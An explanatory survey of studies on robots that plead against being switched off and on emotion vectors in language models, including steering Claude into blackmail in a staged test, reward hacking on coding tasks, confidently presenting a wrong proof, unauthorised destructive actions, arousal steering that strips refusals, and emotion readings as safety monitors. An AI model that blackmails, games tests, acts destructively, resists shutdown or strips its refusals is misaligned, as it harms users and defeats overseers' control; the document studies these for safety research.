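The style of conversation made no significant difference to how many people left the robot on. Some of the 14 who did gave more than one reason. Eight said they felt sorry for it because it was afraid of the dark, and six said they did not want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether it would go on interacting with them, two worried about doing something wrong, and one was surprised. One man said that "fear is a strong emotion" and that a good person does not want to cause it in anyone or anything.

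These people reasoned that a robot afraid of the dark presumably wants to stay on, much as the players in de Melo's experiments worked out an agent's goals from its face. But nothing in NAO judged the dark to be undesirable, and its fear was one scripted line used only for display.

### Why the machine-like robot got the longest pause

In Horstmann and colleagues' study, people hesitated longest before switching off a robot that had spoken impersonally and then suddenly said it was scared. The researchers had expected the longest hesitation over the sociable robot. People liked that robot better, and those who liked it more reported more stress afterwards, but they did not take longer to switch it off.

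Horstmann and colleagues think the plea clashed with people's existing impression of NAO as a machine. After ten minutes of impersonal phrases such as "Let us continue", people needed time to make sense of an outburst that seemed to come from something with a will of its own. Those who had heard the robot talk about the giant pizza were already used to personal remarks, so the plea puzzled them less.

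This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and they did not measure surprise or mental effort. The 14.4-second average also comes from only about 14 people, whose times varied so much (the standard deviation was 15.4 seconds) that a few very slow ones could account for much of it. Curiosity may also have played a part, so a long pause is poor evidence of sympathy. The plea lengthened the pause only among people who were keen on technology, and Horstmann and colleagues suggest that they were waiting to see what the robot would do next.

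### Treating machines as social beings

The experiment grew out of the media equation, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's 1996 theory that people automatically apply social rules to computers and other media. For thousands of years only humans talked and took turns in conversation, so people respond to these cues even when they come from a machine. In experiments by Nass's group, people applied gender stereotypes to computers with voices and gave more help to a computer that had done a lot of work for them.

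The cues can be very slight. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws while an industrial robot arm with no face or voice leaned over as if interested. The students then switched it off. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. Seventeen of these 20 described the movement negatively, with words such as "dying" and "lifeless". For the other half, the arm slowly folded up before the motors cut out. Three of those 20 described the movement negatively, and most of the rest said the arm was going to sleep or returning to its place.

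A designer can evidently make switching a robot off feel less like killing it. That might make people more willing to use the switch, but Oberlender and Erel measured what the students said about the arm, not how readily they would switch it off again. The students also rated the folding arm as more likeable, intelligent and alive, and any of these impressions might make them more reluctant to switch it off.

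Expressions of distress add to the effect. Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University asked people to shake a robot, and they were more likely to feel guilty when it cried or widened its eyes than when it did nothing, according to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) studied 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 who spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot. At the end, the robot was ordered into a closet and complained of unfair treatment. Live Science's *Robots Could Be Future Playmates for Kids* reports that the children believed it had mental states, although two technicians were controlling it from another room.

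### Other robots that begged

Eleven years before the Duisburg experiment, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people in Eindhoven play Mastermind with iCat, a robot with an expressive cat's face (*Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!*). iCat made either good or poor suggestions, and either asked politely to make them or insisted that it was its turn. The instructions warned that switching it off would erase its memory and personality for ever. When the experimenter told participants by walkie-talkie to switch it off, iCat begged every one of them to leave it on. Its speech slowed as they turned the dial, like that of the computer HAL in the film *2001*.

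All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off, but they took longer when it had been helpful. They took an average of 34.5 seconds when it gave good advice politely, 17.7 when it gave poor advice politely, 15.3 when it gave good advice pushily, and 11.8 when it gave poor advice pushily. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that people saw the helpful robot as more alive and were returning a favour. They admit that people may also have hesitated because a clever robot looked more expensive. Only eight people met the robot that was both clever and polite, and because every robot begged, the experiment cannot show how much the begging added to the delay.

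Friendliness made people pause longer before switching off the robot in Eindhoven but not in Duisburg. This may be because iCat had helped people with a game, whereas NAO's friendliness was small talk. If help matters most, people will find it hardest to switch off machines that have served them well, including any that have just developed a fault.

In Duisburg, people could leave NAO on without disobeying anyone. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, instead told 106 students in Debrecen, Hungary, to switch NAO off after a short task with it. As each student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33%) left it on. The proportion was similar whether they had supervised the robot, worked with it as an equal or only talked to it. Those who had supervised it were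 quicker to refuse the request and slower to accept it.

The 33% overstates how many students defied the instruction, because it includes those who told the experimenter behind a partition that they did not know what to do. Asking a human is sensible when a robot does something unexpected. The study also had no silent robot for comparison. Students who felt tense about the request or uncomfortable with the robot were more likely to leave it on, so unease may have mattered as much as pity.

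Chance alone can't explain why a third of people in Debrecen left the robot on and nobody in Eindhoven did. NAO's humanoid body is one possible reason, but Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, found that a humanoid appearance made no significant difference to how people responded when a robot protested against an order. Another possible reason is that NAO said it was afraid, whereas iCat's recorded plea expressed only disbelief. None of these experiments included the non-emotional comparison needed to test that, such as a NAO that says "Please leave me on" in a flat voice and gives no reason. The six people in Duisburg who mentioned the robot's will might well have complied with a flat request too.

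People can also resist the loss of a chatbot that has no body. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examined how users of AI companions made sense of a companion being discontinued. Many thought of the companion as separate from the company's platform, so they could see it as intact but constrained by the company. Those who thought the loss was reversible kept trying to repair it. If a developer withdrew a companion because it was unsafe, such users might blame the developer and try to get the companion back, even if the chatbot had never asked to stay. Some companion apps do make such appeals when a user tries to leave.

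### What a plea does to an off switch

An off switch protects people only if somebody presses it. In Duisburg, a one-sentence plea from the robot raised the share of people who left it on from 2% to 30%. Any manufacturer could add such a sentence at almost no cost, and the robot needed no emotion model to say it. The plea gave people no information about whether leaving the robot on was safe.

However, the circumstances made it easy to give in. Leaving NAO on harmed nobody, and the experimenter had given people a choice. They found the decision fairly easy, with an average rating of 75 on a scale from 1 to 101, and 30 of the 43 who heard the plea switched the robot off anyway. People would probably switch off a robot that was about to pour boiling water on someone, even if it said it was afraid of the dark. People also override their sympathy when a human insists. Horstmann and colleagues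 describe another of Bartneck's experiments, in which every participant followed orders to give a robot the highest electric shock, although they felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for it.

Delay may be the more realistic danger. After a functional conversation, the plea added about ten seconds to the average hesitation, and a robot moving at half a metre per second travels five metres in that time. Őrsi (2024), in *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions*, warns about such pauses among workers in dangerous jobs, and worries that people with limited mental capacity might listen to a playful robot instead of the professionals caring for them. These experiments included neither group. Their participants were mostly healthy young students with no urgent task.

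Many people in the Duisburg experiment also had trouble working the off button. Of the 71 who tried to switch NAO off, 35 needed more than one attempt, and eight of those needed between four and seven. Eleven people needed help from the experimenter. In an emergency, a button that half of users fail to work the first time could be a bigger obstacle than the robot's plea, though Horstmann and colleagues treat the difficulty as a detail of measurement.

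### When the objection is true

In Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*, Bartneck advises people to switch off today's robots because they "do not care". That answers a robot that objects because it is afraid of the dark, but a robot may have better reasons to object. Briggs and Scheutz (2014), in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, argue that robots in ethically sensitive settings will receive orders they should question, and that ideally they could talk the operator out of an unethical one. On this view, a robot that could never influence the operator would be less safe.

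The argument applies to some orders to switch off. Oberlender and Erel's arm collapsed when its motors cut out. If such an arm were lowering a care-home resident into a bath, the person at the switch would need to know that. "I am holding someone" would be a useful objection because it points to a danger the person can check by looking. Adding "and I'm scared" might get a faster response, but it would also make the warning harder to tell apart from NAO's plea. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz report evidence that a protest in words can be useful without being spoken aloud, so a line of text on a screen beside the switch might be enough.

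The switch should still work, since a faulty robot may be wrong about what it is holding. People who have learned that robots make false pleas may also ignore true warnings. Researchers could test whether people respond correctly to both by making half of a robot's objections true, then counting how many people wait when there is a danger and how many press the switch when there is none. The Duisburg experiment could easily have included a true objection. The experimenter had just announced that the data was still being saved, so NAO could have asked for a few more minutes to finish saving it, and people would have had a good reason to leave it on.

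## Changing emotion representations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

NAO's plea was scripted, but the emotion vectors that Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned from human writing can change what it does. Anthropic's researchers could strengthen or weaken these vectors while the model worked, without changing the task, and count how often it behaved badly.

### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels an emotion. For each of 171 emotion words, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers that the model computes at every token. They averaged the activity from the 50th token of each story onward, because the emotion might not be clear before then.

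The vector for an emotion is the average for its own stories minus the average across all the emotions:

v = (average activity in "desperate" stories) − (average activity across all emotions)

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers. If it averages (5, 2) in the desperate stories and (2, 2) across all emotions, the "desperate" vector is the difference, (3, 0). The second number cancels out because it reflects something all the stories share, such as being short pieces of fiction. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the main patterns of activity they found in emotionally neutral text, since those patterns probably have little to do with emotion.

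To steer the model, the researchers add the vector back in:

h′ = h + s · m · v

Here h is the activity at one point in the model, v is the emotion vector scaled to a length of 1, m is the typical size of the activity at that point, and s is the strength of the push. If m is 10 and s is 0.5, steering with the "desperate" vector above adds (5, 0) to h. A negative s pushes the model away from the emotion.

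Because the model wrote the stories, the vectors reflect its own idea of each emotion, much of it presumably learned from fiction. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore checked the vectors against other text. In a large collection of documents, each vector was most active in passages that expressed its emotion. The "desperate" vector also raised the probability of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". In the most convincing check, a user tells the model that they took a dose of Tylenol for back pain and asks for advice, and only the size of the dose varies. As the dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the reply, and the "calm" vector becomes less active. The wording hardly changes, so the vectors must be responding to the danger.

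### Does the emotion change what the model prefers?

The researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between them in pairs, 4,032 counting each order separately. They converted the choices into ratings like those used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

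Sofroniew and colleagues then split the activities into two equal groups and steered the model only while it read the activities in one group. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would choose one of them about 77% of the time after that activity gained 212 points, or about 15% of the time after it lost 303. Across the 35 vectors they tested, those whose activation had correlated more strongly with high ratings before steering also tended to raise ratings more when added (the correlation was 0.85).

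The effect is real but limited. A gain of 212 points would raise the fraud option's score to only 795, still far below the score for formatting tables. It is also unclear what the steering changed. Adding the "blissful" representation while the model reads "format data into tables" might work like inserting the word "delightful" into the sentence, in which case the model would be responding to a different description of the task, with its preferences unchanged.

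### Blackmail in a staged test

A choice that could harm somebody is a better test of safety. In an evaluation Anthropic had used before, the model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. The model reads company emails showing that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. It could use the affair to blackmail him.

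Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of blackmail scenarios. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports that steering toward "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, while steering toward "calm" lowered it to zero. Other emotion vectors had less straightforward effects.

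| Change to the model | What happened |
|---|---|
| None | blackmail in 22% of cases |
| More "desperate" | blackmail in 72% |
| More "calm" | no blackmail |
| Less "calm" | extreme replies, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." |
| Moderately more "anger" | more blackmail |
| Much more "anger" | the model told the whole company about the affair |
| Less "nervous" | more blackmail |

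The "desperate" vector also became active without steering. It rose while the model read the executive's frantic emails, then again as the model reasoned that "only 7 minutes remain" and decided on blackmail. It returned to normal once the model went back to ordinary emails.

This is strong evidence that a state corresponding to an emotion can help control behavior, and the effect is large. Engineers had built the link between Arkin's guilt variable and the helicopter's weapons, but researchers discovered the link between emotion representations and behavior in Claude. Researchers still dispute whether the emotion itself or something that accompanies it causes the effect.

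Weakening "nervous" made the model more willing to blackmail, perhaps because nervousness goes with hesitation, so the results do not support a simple rule that unpleasant emotions are dangerous. With strong anger, counting only blackmail can be misleading. A model that exposes the affair to everyone has given up its leverage, so it no longer counts as a blackmailer, but the executive is worse off than if it had only threatened him.

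The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely commits blackmail in these tests even without steering, so the "calm" vector has little to prevent. Steering can also hold an emotion at a level the model might never reach without it. The 72% therefore shows what the "desperate" vector can do, but it is weak evidence of how often a desperate situation would lead to blackmail in ordinary use.

### Cheating in an even tone

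In the second case, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within a very short time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that the lists in the tests all had a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, and it submitted a program that passed the tests but didn't work for lists in general.

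Suppose the numbers in every test list were evenly spaced. A program could then pass the tests by adding the first and last numbers, multiplying by the length of the list and halving the result. For 2, 4, 6, 8 this correctly gives 20, but for 2, 4, 6, 20 it gives 44 instead of 32. A user who trusted the passed tests would discover the error only when wrong totals turned up.

Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the model's first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating and fell when the tests passed. Across a set of similar tasks, steering with the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking, while steering with the "calm" vector reduced it.

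Weakening "calm" and strengthening "desperate" increased cheating equally, but the resulting text was quite different. With "calm" weakened, the model's text included capitals, the question "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" and celebration when the tests passed. With "desperate" strengthened, the reasoning was in some cases methodical and showed no visible emotion.

Unlike the omelette robot's sadness, which was only for show, the emotion here affected the model's decisions without being visible. A user would have had no warning, even from reading the model's written reasoning, which is why Anthropic is interested in monitoring the vectors directly. Sofroniew and colleagues also advise against training models to suppress emotional language, because such training might leave the underlying representation in place and teach the model to mask it. Their experiment doesn't test that, since they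 steered a finished model and did not train one to hide anything, but it does show that a model can write calmly while its "desperate" vector is strong.

Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion vectors also influence sycophancy, but steering a model away from sycophancy can make it harsher. If a user proudly presents a business plan with a fatal flaw, a sycophantic reply praises the plan, while a harsh one points out the flaw with contempt. No single setting of a "loving" or "calm" vector is therefore safe for every conversation. Developers who train chatbots to sound warm face a related problem.

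### No lasting mood

EMA agents carry a mood from one event to the next, and the guilt value in Arkin's helicopter persists until the mission ends. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a comparable lasting state in Claude and found no evidence of one. The vectors are local, meaning they represent whichever emotion matters for the text the model is reading or about to write. If the model tells a story about a frightened child, the vectors represent the child's emotions and may return to representing the assistant's when the story ends.

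Earlier events in a conversation can still influence Claude. At every step, a language model can use the earlier text and the internal activity that went with it, so five failed tests can affect the sixth attempt. A new conversation starts without that record, so a bad session with one user can't carry over to the next. In that respect, Claude is safer than the care robot whose good mood sent it to the door instead of the wet floor.

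Locality makes readings harder to interpret, though. High "desperate" activity may reflect Claude's own situation, that of a character in a story, or that of an executive begging a colleague to keep quiet. In the blackmail test, it shifted between the executive's situation and Claude's within a few emails.

Developers also change how active the emotion vectors normally are, whether or not they intend to. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors came from the first stage of training, on human text. The later stage, which turned Claude Sonnet 4.5 into an assistant, made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. They suggest choosing text for the first stage that shows people staying resilient under pressure, and teaching models not to associate a failed software test with desperation. Nobody has yet shown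 that either approach makes a model cheat less.

### Do other models have the same vectors?

Only Anthropic can examine Claude's internal activity, so other researchers have looked for emotion vectors in models that anyone can download. Jeong studied 20 of the 171 emotions in models far smaller than Claude, and used cosine similarity to measure how distinct the emotions' vectors were. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

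The vectors for "happy" and "sad" did not point in roughly opposite directions in any of the small models, as one would expect them to. The lowest similarity between the two was 0.32, in SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). Part of the reason is that almost all representations in these models point roughly the same way. Unemotional factual sentences had an average similarity of 0.81 in SmolLM2, so its emotion vectors, at 0.36, were much more distinct than expected by chance. In Gemma-3 1B, however, the figure for factual sentences was 0.99, which left hardly any room for emotions to differ. The method that worked on Claude evidently doesn't work unchanged on these small models.

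Steering still worked when Jeong tested it on nine models, the smallest of them GPT-2 from 2019. A separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 pairs of texts. With GPT-2, doubling the strength of steering from "aggressive" to "calm" cut the classifier's estimate of anger from 0.95 to 0.04. But steering also caused Qwen 2.5 to produce Chinese words related to the emotion, and Llama 3.2's text became incoherent at high strengths.

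Two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, show a similar broad layout. The main axis of their emotion vectors correlates with valence at up to 0.76 and 0.83 respectively, close to the 0.81 in Claude. Correlations with arousal are much less consistent and depend on which model wrote the stories.

This evidence suggests that emotion vectors exist and affect the tone of a model's writing. It supports the safety claims less strongly, because Jeong measured whether text sounded calm or desperate, and Claude cheated while sounding composed, which shows that tone can reveal little about conduct.

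### Arousal, refusals and flattery

Other researchers have measured behavior in open models. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered along two general directions, valence and arousal, instead of 171 separate emotions. They computed emotion vectors for Llama-3.1-8B from 211,225 emotion-labeled texts, asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion, and found the two directions that best matched its ratings.

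Pushing the model harder towards high arousal made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard collection of such requests, refusals fell from 87% to 5% at the strongest push. Pushes in random directions made almost no difference. The pattern was the same in two Qwen3 models, though it took a push about seven times as strong.

Lowering arousal had the opposite effect, but the model refused so many harmless requests that it would be of little use. Researchers built OKTest and XSTest largely to test whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. With arousal at its lowest, refusals rose from 20% to 86% on OKTest and from 8% to 86% on XSTest.

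High arousal also increased sycophancy, but only slightly. These tests count an answer as sycophantic if it matches an opinion the user has revealed. On political questions, the model gave sycophantic answers 78% of the time without steering, 84% with higher arousal and 61% with lower arousal. Valence had less regular effects. On one set of questions, steering toward either pleasant or unpleasant emotions made the model less sycophantic.

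Sun and colleagues propose an explanation for the refusals based on individual words. In Llama, 77% of refusals contain "I can't", and none of the helpful answers do. Many helpful answers start with "Here". A language model scores every possible next word by how well the word's vector lines up with the model's current activity. The vectors for refusal words lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal side, so pushing the activity the other way lowers the score of "can't" and raises that of "Here". Once the model has written "Here", the rest of a helpful answer tends to follow.

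The first words of the answers to HarmBench fit this account.

| Push along arousal | Requests where a refusal word was the likeliest first word | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 97% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 94% | 90.0% |
| none | 91% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 88% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 68% | 59.5% |

Sun and colleagues tested whether 21 refusal and compliance words were essential by freezing the words' scores at their unsteered values. Refusals dropped from 86.5% to 26% even without steering, while freezing the scores of 21 random words changed nothing. This shows that the model needs those words to refuse, but the result is puzzling because fixing scores at the values they already had should make no difference.

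The same test suggests that arousal does not affect refusals only through those 21 words. With the words frozen, a mild push towards low arousal still raised refusals from 26% to 44%. Arousal also had a cleaner effect on refusals than valence, even though the two groups of words differ, on average, about three times as much in valence as in arousal. Sun and colleagues do not claim that steering works only through word scores.

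If the explanation is even partly right, the emotion in these experiments mainly changes which opening word the model is likely to produce, and has little to do with fear or excitement as reasons for acting. The "desperate" vector does make words like "urgent" more likely, but Claude's blackmail is harder to explain this way because the model planned the threat over several steps.

Sun and colleagues also compared arousal with a non-emotional direction that earlier researchers had found in Llama, which corresponds to refusal. This direction is at nearly a right angle to both valence and arousal. Pushing against it at a strength of 0.30 cut refusals of harmful requests to 2%, compared with 59% for an equally strong push along arousal. The refusal direction is therefore a better tool than emotion for removing an open model's safeguards. However, it did not give steady control of sycophancy,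 whereas arousal affected both sycophancy and refusal.

### An induced emotion that improved safety

The "calm" vector reduced blackmail and cheating in Claude. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report a second positive result in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*. They steered Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control), each on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave it requests from HarmBench and estimated the probability of harmful, biased or made-up output.

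Compared with the neutral state, the risk was 52.7% lower in a mildly unpleasant state (valence −3) and 21.7% lower in a mildly calm one (arousal −3). High dominance (+6) lowered it by 68.3%, but the model then gave many generic "I cannot answer" replies, so some of that drop came from the same overcaution that low arousal produced in Llama.

These reductions are relative, so they are hard to judge without the starting rate. A fall of 52.7% could take the risk from 60% to 28% or from 4% to 2%. The researchers also tried a range of settings and then picked the best ones. To check that the steering acted on emotion, they altered randomly chosen features instead, but they did this on a logic test and not on the safety requests.

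The finding about valence does fit results from the other models. Claude committed more blackmail when it was less nervous. Llama refused up to 94% of harmful requests when it was pushed moderately towards unpleasantness, but only 30% when the push was extreme. A little unease may make a model more careful, while a lot may make it reckless or incoherent. Psychologists describe a similar curve for arousal and performance in people, but agreement among three models on different tests is weak evidence for a general law.

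A safer state could also make an agent worse at its job. Sun and colleagues built an agent from Qwen3-8B that planned tasks, judged its own plans and carried them out. Its success rate was highest at an arousal of +3, 16.7% higher than at neutral, but harmful output was least likely at −3. A valence of −3 was best for both. A developer who chose the arousal setting only by task success would therefore have picked +3 over the safer −3.

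### Emotion in the prompt

Ordinary users can't steer a model's internal activity directly, but emotional phrases in their messages can evidently shift it some way along the same directions. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, adding negative emotional phrases to requests shifted Llama's activity towards unpleasantness and low arousal, and the phrase with the largest effect raised refusals by 30 percentage points.

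Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether a narrator's emotion changes a model's verdict on what the narrator did. They had GPT-5.1 add a feeling, such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse", to short accounts such as "buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter". Seven models then rated each version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

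A second set of examples came in groups of four claims. In one group, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary or your birthday, and unreasonable because his brother has died or you cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims and counted how often the unreasonable pair ranked above the reasonable pair.

| Model | Change in rating of everyday acts: positive emotion / negative emotion | Groups with the verdict reversed: positive / negative |
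|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 / −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 / −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 / +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 / −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 / +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 / −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 / −0.24 | 4% / 3% |

The more capable models were much steadier, so this weakness may shrink as models improve. But small models still matter because they need little enough computing power to run inside phones and household robots.

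The emotion in this experiment is the narrator's, and there is no evidence that the model entered an emotional state of its own. A narrator's emotion is sometimes relevant to judging an act, though joy has no bearing on whether someone who cheated deserves a dinner. Remorse is unpleasant, but it made the models judge acts as more acceptable, and a human judge might also be more lenient toward someone who is sorry. Relief often made the models judge acts as less acceptable, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator expected trouble.

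Four people rated 100 of the everyday accounts. Their average ratings rose slightly with both kinds of emotion, by 0.20 points for positive and 0.25 for negative. Only one of the four followed the models' pattern of raising ratings for positive emotions and lowering them for negative ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that the models judge differently from people, but four raters are too few to show how people in general judge. The experiment also did not test an irrelevant unemotional phrase, such as "On a Tuesday", which would have shown how often any rewording reverses a small model's verdict.

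Emotional context made less difference when a model had to act and learn from the results. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models imagine a scene that would provoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, and then play the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that psychologists use to study risky choices. A player draws repeatedly from four decks. Two pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run because of heavy penalties, and the other two pay $50 a draw and make a profit.

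In most combinations of model and agent design, the emotion made no significant difference to how well the agents learned to avoid the bad decks. Anger affected behavior in a few combinations, but it didn't reliably lead to worse play. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier when angry, while the same design built on GPT-oss-20b took longer to settle. With another design, GPT-oss-20b was less likely to recover from a bad start when angry.

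These results seem to conflict with the negotiation experiments, where an angry buyer almost never reached a deal. But those buyers had instructions to be angry at the other side, and being firm and rude is itself a way of negotiating. In the card game, the anger came from an imagined scene unrelated to the cards. Ho and colleagues left the scene in the conversation throughout, but in each round the agent had to respond to its latest win or loss. If emotion representations in these models are as local as Claude's, anger from the earlier scene would be unlikely to become active when the agent chose a deck.

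## Emotion readings as a safety monitor: the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated in an even tone, a developer who read only its text would not have noticed anything wrong. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore propose measuring a model's emotion vectors during training and deployment. A sudden rise in the "desperate" reading would warn developers that the model may be about to misbehave, so they could examine its output more closely. Nobody can list in advance every way a model might go wrong, but many kinds of trouble could raise the "desperate" reading, so monitoring it might catch many of them.

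Harmless situations can raise the reading too. In Sonnet 4.5, "desperate" rose when the model detected that it was using up its token budget late in a coding session. If 100 of 100,000 sessions involve cheating, and a monitor flags 80 of those and 2% of the honest ones, it will raise 2,078 alarms, and only about one in 26 will involve cheating. That is accurate enough for choosing which sessions to check again, but not for deciding when to stop a model.

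Anthropic also took such readings from Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It reported them in April 2026 in the model's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Some results support the proposal, but others are evidence against it.

### Desperation during failed tasks

Mythos Preview's "desperate" and "frustrated" vectors became more active when the model failed repeatedly at a task, sometimes just before it cheated. In one transcript, the model had to prove an algebraic inequality that has no proof. "Desperate" rose during the honest attempts and stayed high while the model wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck". It fell when the model settled for a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero, and jumped again when the model briefly doubted that this would work. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as the model confidently presented its final proof,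 which was wrong.

In another transcript, a software tool returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to work around the problem. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, while "desperate" rose slowly as the workarounds became stranger. "Sorry" rose at the end, as the model drafted and redrafted an apology for having no answer. A monitor would have flagged this session even though the model finished honestly. The alarm would still have been useful because it would have drawn attention to the broken tool. Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and fix badly designed training tasks.

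The researchers did not steer the model in these cases, so the readings show that desperation can precede cheating, but not that it causes cheating. A simple counter of failed attempts would also have raised an alarm long before the 847th attempt, just as a timer could replace the vacuum cleaner's "frustration". An emotion reading is worth the effort only if it detects something the counter misses.

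A desperation monitor would also have to exclude other people's desperation. Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare thousands of tasks in pairs and pick the more helpful one in each pair. Tasks it ranked higher tended to have higher "desperate" readings (correlation 0.48), presumably because the most helpful tasks often involve people in serious trouble.

### Relaxed and destructive

To study another kind of misconduct, Anthropic's researchers collected real coding sessions in which Claude had, without permission, done something hard to undo, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. They cut each transcript off just before the destructive step, then had an early version of Mythos Preview continue from there while they steered it with different vectors, including some for personality traits.

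| Vectors added | Stopping to think first | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | less often | more often |
| Unpleasant emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | more often | less often |
| Careful traits, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | more often | less often |

The pattern was the same without steering. Just before a destructive action, vectors for pleasant emotions were more active, and those for unpleasant emotions less active, than in similar sessions where the model stopped to think.

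These results show that a happier model is not always a safer one. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" made Mythos Preview more likely to destroy somebody's work, although "calm", which means almost the same thing, had reduced blackmail and cheating in Sonnet 4.5. A developer who relied on the Sonnet 4.5 result and made every model as calm as possible might therefore make some of them less safe. A monitor that watched for distress would tend to give its most reassuring readings just before a destructive action.

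Anthropic calls the finding "somewhat unexpected" and suggests an explanation from human psychology. People in a bad mood brood and feel less able to act, so unpleasant emotions may push the model to stop and think, and pleasant ones to act at once. This fits with Sonnet 4.5 blackmailing more often when it was less "nervous".

It may also explain why desperation has the opposite effect. A model needs little reasoning to see that deleting a colleague's files is risky, but a model facing an impossible test has already reasoned at length, and more reasoning may be how it finds the shortcut. This is a guess, but if it is right, the effect of an emotion depends on what the model would discover by reasoning longer.

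### Emotions, or situations that people describe with emotion words?

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, argues that the vectors may not represent emotions. Peiris noticed that the system card presents the findings on desperation in a section on the model's welfare and those on destructive actions in a section on its safety, with no attempt to reconcile them. Peiris proposes two hypotheses that could explain the results.

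According to the functional-emotions hypothesis, the model has internal states that work as emotions do in people. A "desperate" state becomes active where a person would be desperate, and makes the model consider fewer options and favour extreme ones. If the hypothesis is right, a developer who keeps the model from becoming desperate is addressing the cause of its extreme behaviour.

According to the situational-context hypothesis, the model represents what kind of situation it is in, including how constrained it is, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone, and continues in the way typical of that situation. The emotion vectors capture only part of this representation. Researchers find them by averaging the model's activity over stories about chosen emotions, so the vectors pick up whatever in the model tends to accompany those emotions. A character with no time and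 no way out is usually called desperate, so a model that represented only "few options left", with nothing emotional about it, would still yield a "desperate" vector. If the hypothesis is right, steering with the emotion vectors works only where the situation and the emotion go together.

Suppose a model represents its situation with two numbers, the first for how few options it has left and the second for how closely people are watching it. If the "desperate" vector is (1, 0), the reading is the first number. A cornered model that nobody is watching, at (4, 0), gives a reading of 4. A model that has plenty of options but is hiding something from a watchful user, at (0, 9), gives a reading of 0, so the monitor doesn't flag it.

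Peiris thinks the situational hypothesis explains the published results better. Perfectionism is a personality trait and paranoia is an emotional state, yet adding either made the model more careful. That is easy to explain if both simply suggest a situation that calls for caution. This is Peiris's strongest point, although a defender of functional emotions can reply that both worked by making the model stop and think.

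The argument from the false proof is weaker. Peiris finds it odd that "satisfied" rises when the model has achieved nothing. But in appraisal theory, an emotion depends on how the agent judges an event, whether or not the judgement is correct, so an agent can be satisfied with a wrong proof, as many people have been.

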